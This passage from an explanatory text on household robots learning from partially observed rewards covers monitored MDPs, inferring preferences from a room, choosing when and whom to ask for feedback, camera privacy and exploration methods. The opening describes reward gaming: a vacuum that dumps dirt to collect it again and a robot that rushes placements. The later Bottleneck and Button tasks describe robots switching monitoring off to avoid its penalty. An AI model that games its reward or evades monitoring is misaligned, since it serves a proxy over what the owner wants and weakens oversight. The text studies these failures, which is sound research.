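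Even when every sensor works, a robot can learn to produce good readings without doing its job well. Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* gives the example of a vacuum cleaner rewarded for the amount of dirt it picks up, which can get more reward by dumping the dirt back on the floor and collecting it again.

*Into My Arms* (2026) describes training a robot to carry and place objects. At first, the robot received a reward for precise placement at every step. It learned to rush to the goal, because arriving sooner meant collecting the reward for longer, and it became less precise. Suppose the robot has 100 steps and its precision is scored from 0 to 1 at each step. Rushing and holding a score of 0.8 for 80 steps earns 64, while taking care and holding a perfect score for 50 steps earns 50.

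The designers fixed this by rewarding the change in the score, $r_t = u_t - u_{t-1}$. Everything between the first and last scores cancels out:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = u_T - u_0$$

From a starting value of 0, the rushed placement now earns 0.8 and the careful one 1. Rewarding the vacuum for the change in how clean the floor is would likewise stop it from dumping its dirt, because dumping would cancel the gain from cleaning. But the vacuum's sensor measures only the dirt coming in, so the designer would need another sensor to measure how clean the floor is.

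Hu and colleagues found that the training equipment can distort the result. When they kept the supporting arm high throughout training, the reward rose quickly because the humanoid was using the arm's support. It then collapsed in a test with the arm just 2 centimetres lower. Lowering the arm gradually during training worked better. A home robot could similarly come to depend on something its sensors don't measure, such as a family member who always moves the chairs before it vacuums.

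### Cameras and the people who see the pictures

A moisture probe reveals very little about a family, but a camera that can detect a spill anywhere in a room also records whoever is there. The image service in *HomeLoop* gives the posture of every visible person and the name of any enrolled person whose head is in view. This information would be useful if somebody had fallen, but it amounts to a record of what each member of the household was doing.

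Using a camera may still let other people see inside the home, because companies often hire workers to label images for training. In December 2022, Eileen Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* that intimate pictures taken by test versions of a Roomba had ended up in private groups on social media. One showed a woman on the toilet. iRobot, which makes the Roomba, had sent the images to Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and contract workers in Venezuela had posted some of them online. iRobot said the robots were special development models and the people who had them at home had agreed to share data. Some testers later told Guo they hadn't understood that strangers would look at the pictures.

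The remote operators for 1X's NEO humanoid raise the same problem, except that they watch live. At the launch, the company's chief executive told *The Wall Street Journal* that operators couldn't take control without the owner's approval, and that owners could mark rooms as off limits and have people blurred in the video. These safeguards also limit supervision, since an operator can't judge work in a room they aren't allowed to see, which a Mon-MDP would represent as an unobserved reward, ⊥.

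Two EU laws cover part of this, though neither would have made it impossible for a labeller to take a screenshot. The General Data Protection Regulation exempts what people do purely within their own household, but a company that stores or labels the footage must still comply. It needs a legal basis for using the images and must collect no more than the purpose requires. The Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers of connected products to fix security flaws, with most of its duties starting in December 2027.

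The robot could protect privacy better by processing each image itself, keeping the reward and deleting the image. The reward is only a number, so a leak would reveal little. But if the software mistook a shadow for a puddle, nobody could look at the image afterwards to find out why.

### What the house already shows

A house contains some evidence of what the family wants before anyone installs a probe or rates the robot's work. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a vase stands unbroken in a busy room, its owner has probably been walking round it. The robot needs to see the house to use this evidence, but the owner doesn't have to do anything extra.

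Their method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the room, such as the number of broken vases. The weights are written θ. For any set of weights, the robot can work out how a person who wanted those things would probably have behaved. It then adds up the probabilities of all the pasts τ that end in the room as it now stands, $s_0$, and looks for the weights that make this total as large as possible:

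$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau\ \text{ending in}\ s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta)$$

For example, suppose the owner, Alice, has crossed the room ten times. If she didn't care about the vase, she would have had a 30 per cent chance of breaking it on each crossing, and the chance of it surviving all ten would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. If she did care, the chance of breaking it might be 1 per cent per crossing, and the chance of it surviving would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. The unbroken vase is therefore about 32 times as likely if she cares. Dust on the vase would be much weaker evidence, because it collects without any effort from her.

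Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated rooms, where the stated task left out something that Alice wanted. They compared it with following the stated task alone and with adding a penalty for any change to the room:

| Simulated room | Stated task only | Penalty for any change | Reward inferred from the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the shortest path | Breaks the vase | Avoids it | Avoids it |
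| Moving toy train | Fails to protect the room | Breaks the train to keep it in one place | Avoids the train and the vase |
| Apples in a basket, no stated task | No reason to do anything in particular | Does nothing | Picks more apples |
| Toy train that needs a new battery | Lets it run down | Lets it run down | Replaces the battery |
| Vase far from Alice's usual route | Breaks the vase | Avoids it | Breaks the vase |

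Alice never goes near the far-away vase, so it survives whether or not she cares about it. Finding it intact is therefore little evidence that she does, and the robot breaks it. When the robot doesn't know where Alice started, it considers more routes she might have taken, including some that pass the vase, and it leaves the vase alone.

The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting in the room. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little about her wishes. If it assumes too long, it still learns what to avoid but may decide she doesn't care about apples, since she could have picked far more than two.

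These tests show that the idea can work, but their conditions were much simpler than those in a real home. The robot knew exactly how each room worked, and the researchers had chosen the relevant features by hand. In a family's house, several people who may want different things shape the state of the rooms, and once a robot has been tidying for a month, that state also partly reflects the robot's own choices. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) later put the state of a room in the same mathematical framework as other kinds of human feedback, by treating it as a choice that people make without meaning to inform the robot.

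Changes that people make afterwards could help separate the two. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, studied feedback in which a person moves objects rather than moving the robot. Dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from everything else nearby, so the reason for the correction is unclear. If the person moves the laptop while the robot's path stays the same, only the laptop can explain the change. In a simulated test with a cup beside the laptop, none of their models could learn from corrections to the arm that the laptop mattered rather than the cup, but one learned it from examples in which the laptop moved. The researchers generated the examples themselves and have yet to study how people would do this at home.

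A more basic limitation is that people don't always keep their homes the way they would like them. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, give the example of Alice's messy room. From the room, the robot would not infer that she wants it tidy, even if she had just asked it to clean. In their experiments, they added the inferred reward to the stated one, with a weight to balance them. Ideally, they write, the robot would notice where the two conflict and ask Alice what she wants.

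## Deciding when to ask for feedback

A household that can't watch its robot all day can still answer a few questions. Each question takes somebody's time, so the robot should ask only when the answer is worth more than the interruption. Researchers give every request a *query cost*, measured in units of reward, and compare it with the extra reward the answer is expected to add.

### What an answer is worth

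Suppose a new plant arrives and the robot doesn't know whether it should be watered every day. There is a 70 per cent chance that watering it always earns +1 and a 30 per cent chance that it always earns −1. Leaving the plant alone earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

A robot that never asks should water the plant, because the average reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Over an endless series of waterings, the discounted reward adds up to 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4.0.

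Now suppose the robot asks once, at the first watering. That watering is still worth 0.4 on average. If the rating is +1, the robot keeps watering, and the later rewards are worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. If it is −1, the robot stops and the later rewards are 0. With a query cost of $c$, the total is

$$0.4 + 0.7 \times 9 + 0.3 \times 0 - c = 6.7 - c$$

Asking is therefore worthwhile if the query cost $c$ is below 2.7, which is the 30 per cent chance that the plant dislikes water times the 9 units of harm that the robot would avoid. In that case, the robot should ask immediately, because waiting until the second watering gives 0.4 + 0.9 × (6.7 − c), which is less than it would get by asking now.

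The same sum for other starting beliefs gives:

| Chance that watering is good | Never asking | Asking once, before the query cost | Highest query cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.45 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 4.0 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 30% | 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Feedback is most useful when the robot is least sure. In the last two rows, the robot waters the plant once just to get the rating, since it would leave the plant alone if it couldn't ask for feedback.

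These figures hold only if the owner is always right. If the owner presses the wrong button 20 per cent of the time, one answer is worth only 0.9 to the robot that started at 70 per cent. If the owner is wrong 30 per cent of the time, one answer is worth nothing, because a "bad" lowers the robot's estimate only to 50 per cent, where stopping watering is no better than continuing.

Two answers can still be useful if the robot asks again after a first "bad" and gives up on the plant after a second. If the owner's mistakes are independent, this plan is worthwhile as long as the penalty for each question is less than about 0.49. A robot that considers one question at a time would never find this plan, because the first question looks worthless by itself.

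### Rules for asking

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study the special case of a Mon-MDP in which the learner can always pay $c$ to see its reward. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, write the total as

$$\text{Return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \left( r_t - i_t\,c \right)$$

where $i_t$ is 1 if the learner asks and 0 if it doesn't. In principle, the learner should ask whenever the expected value of the answer is greater than $c$, but the exact value is intractable to compute for all but tiny problems, since it depends on every later question the learner might ask.

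Krueger and colleagues work out some properties of a good rule. If the learner faces the same choice repeatedly for a known number of rounds, it should ask for a while and then stop for good. In a round when it doesn't ask, it learns nothing, and it has fewer rounds left in which to use an answer.

A cost for observing rewards also increases the loss from comparing nearly equal options. A learner normally loses very little by trying both, but here it incurs the full cost $c$ each time it observes a reward, however close the options are. In the worst case, the total loss over $n$ rounds grows in proportion to $n^{2/3}$ instead of $n^{1/2}$, so going from a thousand rounds to a million multiplies the loss by 100 instead of about 32.

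In longer chores, many ratings are useless because they couldn't change what the robot does. Schulze and Evans give the example of a path with no turnings until a fork at the end. The learner should ask only at the fork, since it has to walk the rest of the path anyway. If the fork comes at the start and leads to two long branches, every reward along both branches matters. A robot can learn where the forks are without asking for ratings, because it sees how the rooms connect even when it doesn't see its reward. It may therefore do best to explore the home first and ask for ratings later.

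The proposed rules approximate the value of an answer in different ways. Under *First-N*, the learner asks about each action in each state the first $N$ times it comes up. The *mind-changing cost heuristic*, from Krueger and colleagues, estimates how many answers in a row it would take to change which option the learner ranks best. The learner asks only if that number times the query cost is smaller than some multiple of the expected loss from committing now. In trials with 10,000 rounds, this heuristic never quite beat the other methods, but it was more robust to changes in the query cost.

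Under a third rule, the learner compares how well it would do with and without knowing a particular reward, and asks more often about rewards when knowing them makes a bigger difference. This rule did better than the others on a path with a late fork, because the learner didn't waste questions on unavoidable steps. On a chain with a reward only at the end, the learner asked too much. When Krueger and colleagues set the query cost high on that chain, a learner that never asked did remarkably well. They call their comparison preliminary, and it covered only very small tasks.

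Schulze and Evans instead have the learner simulate possible futures, including ones in which it pays for an answer. This is harder than it sounds. A simulated question pays off only if the simulated learner then makes good use of the answer, for many steps, and ordinary simulations fill in those steps with choices that ignore it. An existing planner called BAMCP therefore asked far too little. Their version, BAMCP++, puts a small Q-learner inside each simulation so that it can use what it finds out. They compared it with the two simpler rules at a query cost of 0.5:

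| Task | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing cost | First-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 25 random tasks | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late fork, 30 attempts | 27.4 | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| Late fork, 50 attempts | 43.5 | 42.1 | 45.2 |
| Early fork, 30 attempts | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Early fork, 50 attempts | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

The highest possible total on the fork tasks is 30 or 50, depending on the number of attempts. BAMCP++ did best over 30 attempts, but First-N overtook it over 50, because First-N had more time to make up the reward it lost by asking about everything and BAMCP++ could not simulate that far ahead properly. The largest of these tasks has ten states. First-N also benefited because all the rewards were about equally noisy, so one value of $N$ suited them all. It would lose this advantage in a home, where an owner may be perfectly consistent about floods but judge the same tidy desk differently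 every day.

Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, started from recorded data with no rewards and studied which states to have rated when only a limited number of ratings was available. The most useful ratings were for states along the best route and states where the learner had to recover after straying from it. Their learner replaced each missing reward with 0 or the lowest possible reward, so a robot that estimates missing rewards with a reward model might need ratings for different states. They could also request a rating for any recorded state, whereas a household robot has to reach a state before someone can rate it.

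In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025) have the robot ask for feedback only when its learning stalls or gets worse. They also limit the number of requests and require a pause after each one. With this rule, a simulated arm learned to pick up a cube in every test with 0.66 requests per success, compared with 1.33 when it could ask at every step. Without help, it succeeded 61 per cent of the time. Asking at random moments also gave 100 per cent success, with 0.63 requests per success. Muraleedharan and Anamika attribute this to the task being so simple that help was useful at almost any time. Their result is good evidence that a robot can ask less often, but it doesn't show that their rule picks better moments than chance.

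### Why optimism fails

Optimism is a standard way to get a reinforcement learner to try new things. The learner starts with high reward estimates for everything it hasn't tried. It tries the option with the highest estimate, lowers that estimate if the actual reward is worse, and moves on to the next. Eventually it has tried everything that might be good.

Optimistic exploration depends on the robot finding out when a reward is smaller than it expected. *Beyond Optimism: Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates the problem with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The robot starts next to the small coin. It can see what a coin is worth only if it first pushes a button, which reduces its total reward.

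Suppose the small coin is worth 0.1 and one step away, the large coin is worth 1 and six steps away, and γ is 0.9. The robot initially assumes both coins are worth 1.

| Plan | Value the robot expects | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left coin | 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Take the right coin | 0.9⁶ × 1 = 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Push the button first, then take either coin | Lower than without the button | Lower than without the button |

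The robot takes the left coin. If it could see the reward, it would learn that the coin is worth only 0.1 and go right next time. Without pushing the button, it sees only ⊥, so its estimate stays at 1 and it keeps taking the left coin forever. It never pushes the button because it already assumes that the coins are as good as they could be, so pushing the button can only reduce the reward it expects. In a home, a robot that assumed watering was good for every unrated plant would water them all and never ask for feedback.

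A reward model doesn't solve this by itself. The model needs observed rewards before it can predict well, and the robot uses those predictions to choose where to go and whether to push the button. Adding small visible rewards along the corridor doesn't help either. Parisi and colleagues consider a version in which each empty cell has a penalty that grows with its distance from the large coin. An optimistic robot still takes the small coin, since that ends the penalties sooner.

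Schulze and Evans found that other common methods fail in the same way. *Thompson sampling* picks one plausible version of the world at random and acts as if it were true. In that version the rewards are already known, so asking would only lower the learner's total reward, and it never asks. Q-learning with occasional random actions asks at first, but it learns that every action is worth exactly $c$ less with a question than without one, and it stops asking before it has learned enough.

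### Going to whatever the robot has tried least

Parisi and colleagues solve this by keeping exploration separate from reward. Their robot counts how often it has taken each action in each state, written $N(s,a)$. States and actions here include the monitor's, so taking the coin with monitoring on is a different entry from taking it with monitoring off. At every step $t$, the robot does the following:

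1. It finds the state and action with the lowest count and makes that pair its goal. A fixed order settles ties, so the robot doesn't keep switching between goals.
2. It calculates the ratio β = log *t* / *N*, using the count for the goal.
3. If β is above a fixed threshold, it takes a step towards the goal.
4. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimated value, as usual.

Since the logarithm grows slowly, the robot explores less and less. With a threshold of 1, it would have to try everything at least 7 times by step 1,000, but only 14 times by step 1,000,000.

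To reach a goal quickly, the robot needs directions. It learns a separate value function $S_g$ for each goal $g$, using the Q-learning update with a different reward:

$$S_g(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,S_g(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[\,1_g + \gamma \max_a S_g(s_{t+1},a)\,\right]$$

Here $1_g$ is 1 if the robot has just taken the goal action in the goal state, and 0 otherwise. The robot can always compute this itself, even when nobody is home. Following the highest value of $S_g$ takes the robot along the fastest route, though random move outcomes complicate this somewhat.

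In the corridor, "large coin, monitoring on" eventually has the lowest count. The robot then pushes the button and walks right, although neither action is best according to its reward estimates. It sees a reward of 1, corrects its reward model, and from then on takes the large coin without pushing the button whenever it isn't exploring.

The proof that this leads to the best policy rests on a limit on exploration. If there are $K$ pairs of state and action, and the robot needs at most $D$ steps on average to reach any of them, the expected share of time it spends exploring up to step $t$ is less than

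$$\frac{K D}{t}\left(\frac{\log t}{\bar\beta} + 1\right)$$

where $\bar\beta$ is the threshold. With 100 pairs, 20 steps and a threshold of 1, this is 25 per cent after 100,000 steps and 3 per cent after a million. It goes to zero, while the count for every pair keeps growing.

Parisi and colleagues compared their method with five others, including optimism and bonuses for novelty, in four small simulated worlds. Most of the worlds are grids with a large coin worth 1, a small distracting coin worth 0.1, and obstacles such as quicksand and toxic clouds. They tested each world with all rewards visible and with five monitors. One monitor randomly hid coins and penalties half the time. The others required the robot to ask, push a button, find whichever expert was available, or complete a sequence of requests, typically with a penalty of 0.2. All the methods used a reward model to fill in missing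 rewards, and each ran 100 times.

Optimism was the best method when every reward was visible and the moves had no randomness, as theory predicts. Hiding half the rewards at random was enough to make it settle on poor policies. Only the new method found the best policy in the great majority of runs in every world with every monitor, and it observed many more rewards than the others did under the monitors.

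This is strong evidence that a robot shouldn't use its estimates of reward to decide where to look for more rewards. But like the table of averages, the method needs a small world in which the robot can undo anything it does, and it keeps trying every action, including the ones that do damage. It would also keep repeating actions that nobody ever rates. The later method in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* eventually assumes that such actions earn the lowest possible reward.

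### Experimenting only when someone is watching

A robot could avoid some of this damage by choosing when to experiment. *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2018) describes a robot that is good at putting cups away but still looking for a quicker method. If it experiments while nobody is there to stop it, it may leave broken glass.

Their method builds on *policy shaping*, in which a person marks single actions as good or bad and the robot treats the marks as advice about what to do rather than as rewards. If an action has Δ more good marks than bad ones, and the person is right with probability $C$, the probability that the action is good is

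$$P = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With $C$ = 0.9, one good mark gives an action a probability of 90 per cent, and two give it about 99 per cent. An action without marks stays at 50 per cent. The robot multiplies each action's probability by the one its own Q-values would assign to that action, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

The new method, attention-modified policy shaping (AMPS), chooses the robot's actions based on whether a person is paying attention. While someone is, the robot splits its choices evenly between actions the person hasn't seen and actions they have approved. When nobody is paying attention, it repeats approved actions. If no action of the required kind is available, it falls back on ordinary policy shaping.

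In a simulated test, a robot pushed a cup to a spot at the edge of a table. It earned 100 for getting there and lost 125 if the cup fell off, so without human advice it would tend to avoid the edge. A program acted as the teacher. When the teacher attended for 20 of 100 rounds, AMPS, which is designed for absent teachers, produced 44 per cent more total reward during learning than ordinary policy shaping. As expected, the advantage fell as attention increased, to 26 per cent when the teacher attended half the time and 6 per cent when it attended constantly.

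The evidence from people is weaker. Fourteen participants supervised a real robot arm doing the same task, and data from ten were usable. AMPS earned slightly more reward while participants were in the laboratory, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. When the researchers continued the training in simulation, the gap was larger but still not statistically significant. They also told the robot when it had someone's attention, so it didn't have to detect this itself. The robot always received its task reward, including the penalty for a fallen cup, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a robot alone in the house gets no reward signal.

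*Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019) lets the robot decide when to ask for the teacher's attention, a decision AMPS leaves to the teacher. The robot calls the teacher over only if it knows no approved action for its current state and has taken a minimum number of actions since its last request. In a simulated task of sorting four cups into two boxes by colour, a robot using Active AMPS earned 11 per cent more reward over the whole of learning than one that had a teacher's attention at fixed intervals. It had attention on an average of 18.7 actions, compared with 184.7 for the other robot.

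Twelve people then taught a real robot while copying out lists of words at another table. They wore red jackets so that an overhead camera could tell when they were standing by the robot. Each person tried three arrangements, in which the robot took twelve actions each time:

| Who decides when the person attends | Actions rated | Words copied | Annoyance (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person (AMPS) | 5.8 | 77 | 1.83 |
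| A fixed schedule | 4.0 | 120 | 1.50 |
| The robot, when unsure (Active AMPS) | 3.0 | 136 | 1.33 |

People copied 77.5 per cent more words with Active AMPS than when they had to decide for themselves when to check on the robot. The fixed schedule produced most of that gain too, so the main benefit seems to come from not having to make that decision. Differences in annoyance and in how well the robot learned afterwards weren't statistically significant, though twelve actions are too few to show much about learning.

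Active AMPS also stops asking about a state once the teacher has approved one action there. This saves the teacher's time, but one mistaken press of "good" could stop the robot from asking about that state for a long time. Even if the approved action is good, the robot won't ask whether another is better.

### Choosing whom to ask

A home often has several people in it, some easier to reach or more likely to know the answer than others. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) studies an office robot that gets lost and asks people working nearby where it is. They tell the robot its location rather than rate its behavior, but it faces a similar decision about whom to ask. It represents each person by where they sit, how often they respond, how often they are right and how disruptive it is to interrupt them.

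The robot learns the response rates and accuracy while operating, by sometimes taking a random action and otherwise following its best current plan. In a small simulation with two people, who responded 70 and 40 per cent of the time, it estimated 67 and 41 per cent. A lost robot can't be sure whose door it is at, so when nobody answers, it attributes part of the failure to each person it might have asked. The estimates may therefore never become exact.

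Learning reduced the robot's average reward. Over 10,000 runs with a possible gain or loss of 10, the learning robot earned 3.02 per run on average, compared with 5.58 for a robot that had full information from the start and 4.74 for one that only followed its current plan and so learned very slowly. Rosenthal and colleagues still prefer the learning robot because the slow learner did very badly whenever it happened to start with the less available person. They also modelled part of their own building, using availability data from a study of 78 offices. The best plan took the robot on a longer route, past more people who were likely to be in.

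The model assigns no penalty to a question that nobody answers, because it assumes the question bothered no one. That may be true if the office is empty, but someone who is too busy to reply may still lose track of what they were doing. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) cites research linking interruptions of nurses to errors in giving medication, and notes that constant device alarms wear staff down.

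Some answers also help more than others. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used records of past interventions to train an exploration robot to predict how far it would get alone and how much a person's help would add. It explored more efficiently and sent fewer unnecessary alerts than a simpler robot that calls for help whenever it has been stuck for 12 seconds. It also helped novice operators without holding back experts. A home robot could similarly learn whose feedback is less useful for a given task, such as that of a teenager whose judgments of whether a desk is tidy never match anyone else's.

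### When to interrupt

How much a robot's question burdens a person depends heavily on what the person is doing. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a computer interrupted people either in the middle of a task or at a natural break. Interruptions in the middle of a task made them slower, more anxious and more prone to errors.

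That suggests waiting until the person has finished, but Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoAsk*, found a drawback. Eighteen people put away household objects in a simulated home while wearing smart glasses that let a robot see what they were doing. In one round they decided what to teach the robot, in another it asked questions while they tidied, and in a third it asked the same kinds of questions afterwards. They rated each round on scales from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean a greater burden:

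| | People decide what to teach | Questions while tidying | Questions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.09 | 3.01 |
| Working out what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| Having to recall what they had been doing | 3.94 | 3.56 | 5.33 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 3.20 | 2.28 |

Questions during the task interrupted people somewhat more, although the overall test for interruption wasn't statistically significant. Questions afterwards made them think back, and one participant returned to the table to look at an object before answering. Eleven of the 18 participants preferred questions during the task, five preferred them afterwards, and two preferred no questions. One interviewee would "rather be interrupted a few times on the spot" than worry later about having left something out. Another wanted a way to pause the questions when busy.

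The participants were aged 19 to 33 and tidied for a single session, so they may have been more patient than a parent who is cooking dinner and has been interrupted by the robot many times before. The questions were about who owned things and where they belonged, not about how well the robot had done. Hu and colleagues also didn't measure whether the answers were accurate, which matters as much as the interruption. In the plant example, an answer from someone who is right 90 per cent of the time is worth 1.8, and one from someone who is right 80 per cent is worth 0.9. If waiting until after dinner reduced the owner's accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent, it would be worthwhile only if it lowered the query cost by more than 0.9.

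Hu and colleagues recommend that just before a robot asks a question, it check again whether the moment is still convenient, because some of their participants had moved on to another object by the time a question arrived. The robot could then ask, wait or drop the question. If it waits, it could keep a picture of the scene, with the owner's permission, and show it to them when it asks.

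## Unwatched places: extend the learned reward or assume the worst

A robot can pick a good moment to ask for feedback only if somebody could answer. In some situations nobody ever can, because the only sensor covers half the room or nobody is home at dusk. The fourth premise of the argument is that judgements the robot has seen are a good guide to those it hasn't. This premise matters most in these situations, because no later judgement will correct a mistake.

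Researchers at the University of Alberta have developed two opposite ways for a robot to handle unwatched places. The robot can treat every reward it can never see as the worst possible, or it can apply what it learned in watched places to unwatched ones.

### Planning for the worst case

In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues begin with the set of problems that the robot can't tell apart from the one it is in. If $M$ is the robot's Mon-MDP, they write this set as $[M]_{\mathbb{I}}$. Every problem in it has the same states, actions, transitions and monitor as $M$. Only the rewards that the monitor never shows can differ, and they can take any value in the allowed range. If the monitor eventually shows every reward, the set contains only $M$.

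The worst problem in the set, $M_\downarrow$, is the one in which every hidden reward has the lowest possible value, $r_{\min}$. A *minimax-optimal* policy is a best policy for that problem:

$$\pi^*_\downarrow \in \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{M_\downarrow}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

$V^{\pi}_{M_\downarrow}(s)$ is the robot's expected return from state $s$ if it follows policy π in $M_\downarrow$. Lowering a hidden reward never raises the value of any policy, so $M_\downarrow$ is the worst case for every policy. The best policy in $M_\downarrow$ is therefore the one with the highest guaranteed return.

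Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can go left, up or right. Going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads to either another snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the robot can never see which. After enough attempts, it assumes that the hidden outcome is a snake and goes up.

In one test world, the chest is worth 1, the gold 0.1 and the snake −10. Going left guarantees only −10, while going up guarantees 0.1. A robot that maximised its average reward would go left if the chance of a chest were above 92 per cent, but it could not work out that chance from anything it observed.

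Kazemipour's thesis retells the example with a plant-watering robot that meets an unfamiliar plant while its owner is away. The robot waters the plant a few times. If it gets no rating, not even a zero, it assumes that the plant is a cactus and stops. Kazemipour argues that if the plant is not a cactus, stopping is suboptimal but not catastrophic. This holds when neglect earns 0, as in the simulated plant worlds, but an owner who comes home to a dead fern might give neglect a much lower reward.

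### Looking for every reward that can be seen

A robot that assumes the worst too early will give up on rewards it could have seen. Suppose it waters a large flower pot, as it should, but the owner happens not to respond. If the robot then assumes a reward of −1, it may never water the pot again and so never learn that watering it was right.

Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, is designed to avoid this. It builds on a 2008 method for ordinary MDPs called model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus. That method records the average reward for each action and how often each state followed another. It then calculates the best policy for this learned model, after adding a bonus to every reward:

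$$\tilde R(s,a) = \bar R(s,a) + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average reward so far and $N$ is the number of times the robot has taken the action in that state. With β = 0.5, the bonus is 0.5 after one try, 0.1 after 25 and 0.05 after 100. The robot therefore favors actions it has rarely tried, but less so as it learns about them.

In a Mon-MDP, the robot has to learn the environment's rewards, the monitor's rewards and how both states change. Monitored MBIE-EB gives each of these its own bonus:

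$$\tilde R = \bar R^E + \bar R^M + \frac{\beta_E}{\sqrt{n_E}} + \frac{\beta_M}{\sqrt{n_M}} + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For a given state, $n_E$ is how often the robot has seen the environment reward for its action, $n_M$ is how often it has taken the monitor action, and $n$ is how often it has taken the two actions together. If the robot waters a fern 100 times and the owner rates five of those waterings, $n_E$ is 5.

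If the monitor never shows the reward for an action, $n_E$ stays at zero, so the robot would remain optimistic and keep trying that action forever. The algorithm therefore replaces the environment reward and its bonus with $r_{\min}$ whenever $n_E$ is zero. This makes the robot pessimistic about everything it hasn't yet seen rated, including actions the owner would rate if the robot tried them again.

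To correct for that, the algorithm has a second learner whose only aim is to see new rewards. During some episodes, the robot ignores the chore and follows this learner, which uses the reward

$$\tilde R_{\text{obs}} = u\left(1 - e^{-b/n}\right) + \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $u$ is 1 if the robot has never seen the environment reward for that action and 0 otherwise, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. The expression in round brackets is a cautious upper estimate of the chance that the monitor will show the reward next time, given that it has not shown it in $n$ tries. If the true chance is μ, the probability of $n$ tries in a row without the reward being shown is $(1-\mu)^n$. Setting this equal to $e^{-b}$ and solving for μ gives the expression in the brackets.

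With $b = 3$, the estimate is 95 per cent after one silence, 26 per cent after ten and 3 per cent after a hundred. The estimate has to fall slowly because some owners rarely answer. An owner who responds to one request in twenty has a 60 per cent chance of staying silent ten times in a row, but only a 0.6 per cent chance of staying silent a hundred times in a row.

Unlike ordinary optimism, the second learner also gives the robot a reason to press a button that turns monitoring on, even if pressing it brings a penalty. The robot spends a smaller share of episodes looking for rewards over time. Under the schedule used in most of the experiments, it searches in all of roughly the first 1,460 episodes, but in fewer than 400 of the next 8,500.

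### Tests and a guarantee

Kazemipour and colleagues tested the algorithm in a grid called *Bottleneck*, which has the chest, gold and snake described above, plus several cells with a reward of −10 that the monitor never shows. As in Parisi and colleagues' *Button* task, the robot can switch monitoring off to avoid the penalty for being monitored. The minimax-optimal policy takes the shortest route to the chest that avoids the snake and the −10 cells, and switches monitoring off on the way if it is on.

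Monitored MBIE-EB found this policy even when monitoring revealed a reward on only 5 per cent of steps, though it learned much more slowly. It needed about 30 per cent fewer steps when it started with a correct description of the monitor. This suggests that a household could save some time by giving its robot the owner's calendar.

The baseline was Parisi and colleagues' earlier method, which sends the robot to whatever it has tried least. That robot kept walking through the hidden cells because its random reward estimates started close to 0 and it never saw anything that would change them. Starting the estimates at −10 fixed this, but the older method still learned more slowly.

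Both new parts were necessary. Without pessimism, the robot visited the hidden cells endlessly. Without the search for new rewards, it did well when monitoring always worked but failed when monitoring worked 5 per cent of the time, because it gave up too early.

*Bottleneck* shows that the robot behaves as the theory prescribes, but it makes pessimism look better than it is, because the hidden cells really were as bad as possible. If they had held treasure, the robot would have seen the same things, behaved the same way, and missed the treasure.

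Monitored MBIE-EB also outperformed the older method in 43 of 48 benchmark combinations of world and monitor, and roughly matched it in the other five. The monitor can show every reward in all 48, so these results are evidence that the robot learns quickly, but they don't test how it handles rewards it can never see.

Kazemipour and colleagues also proved the first limit on how long learning takes in a Mon-MDP. With a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, the robot's policy comes within ε of the minimax-optimal value on all but about

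$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H}{\varepsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^5 \rho}$$

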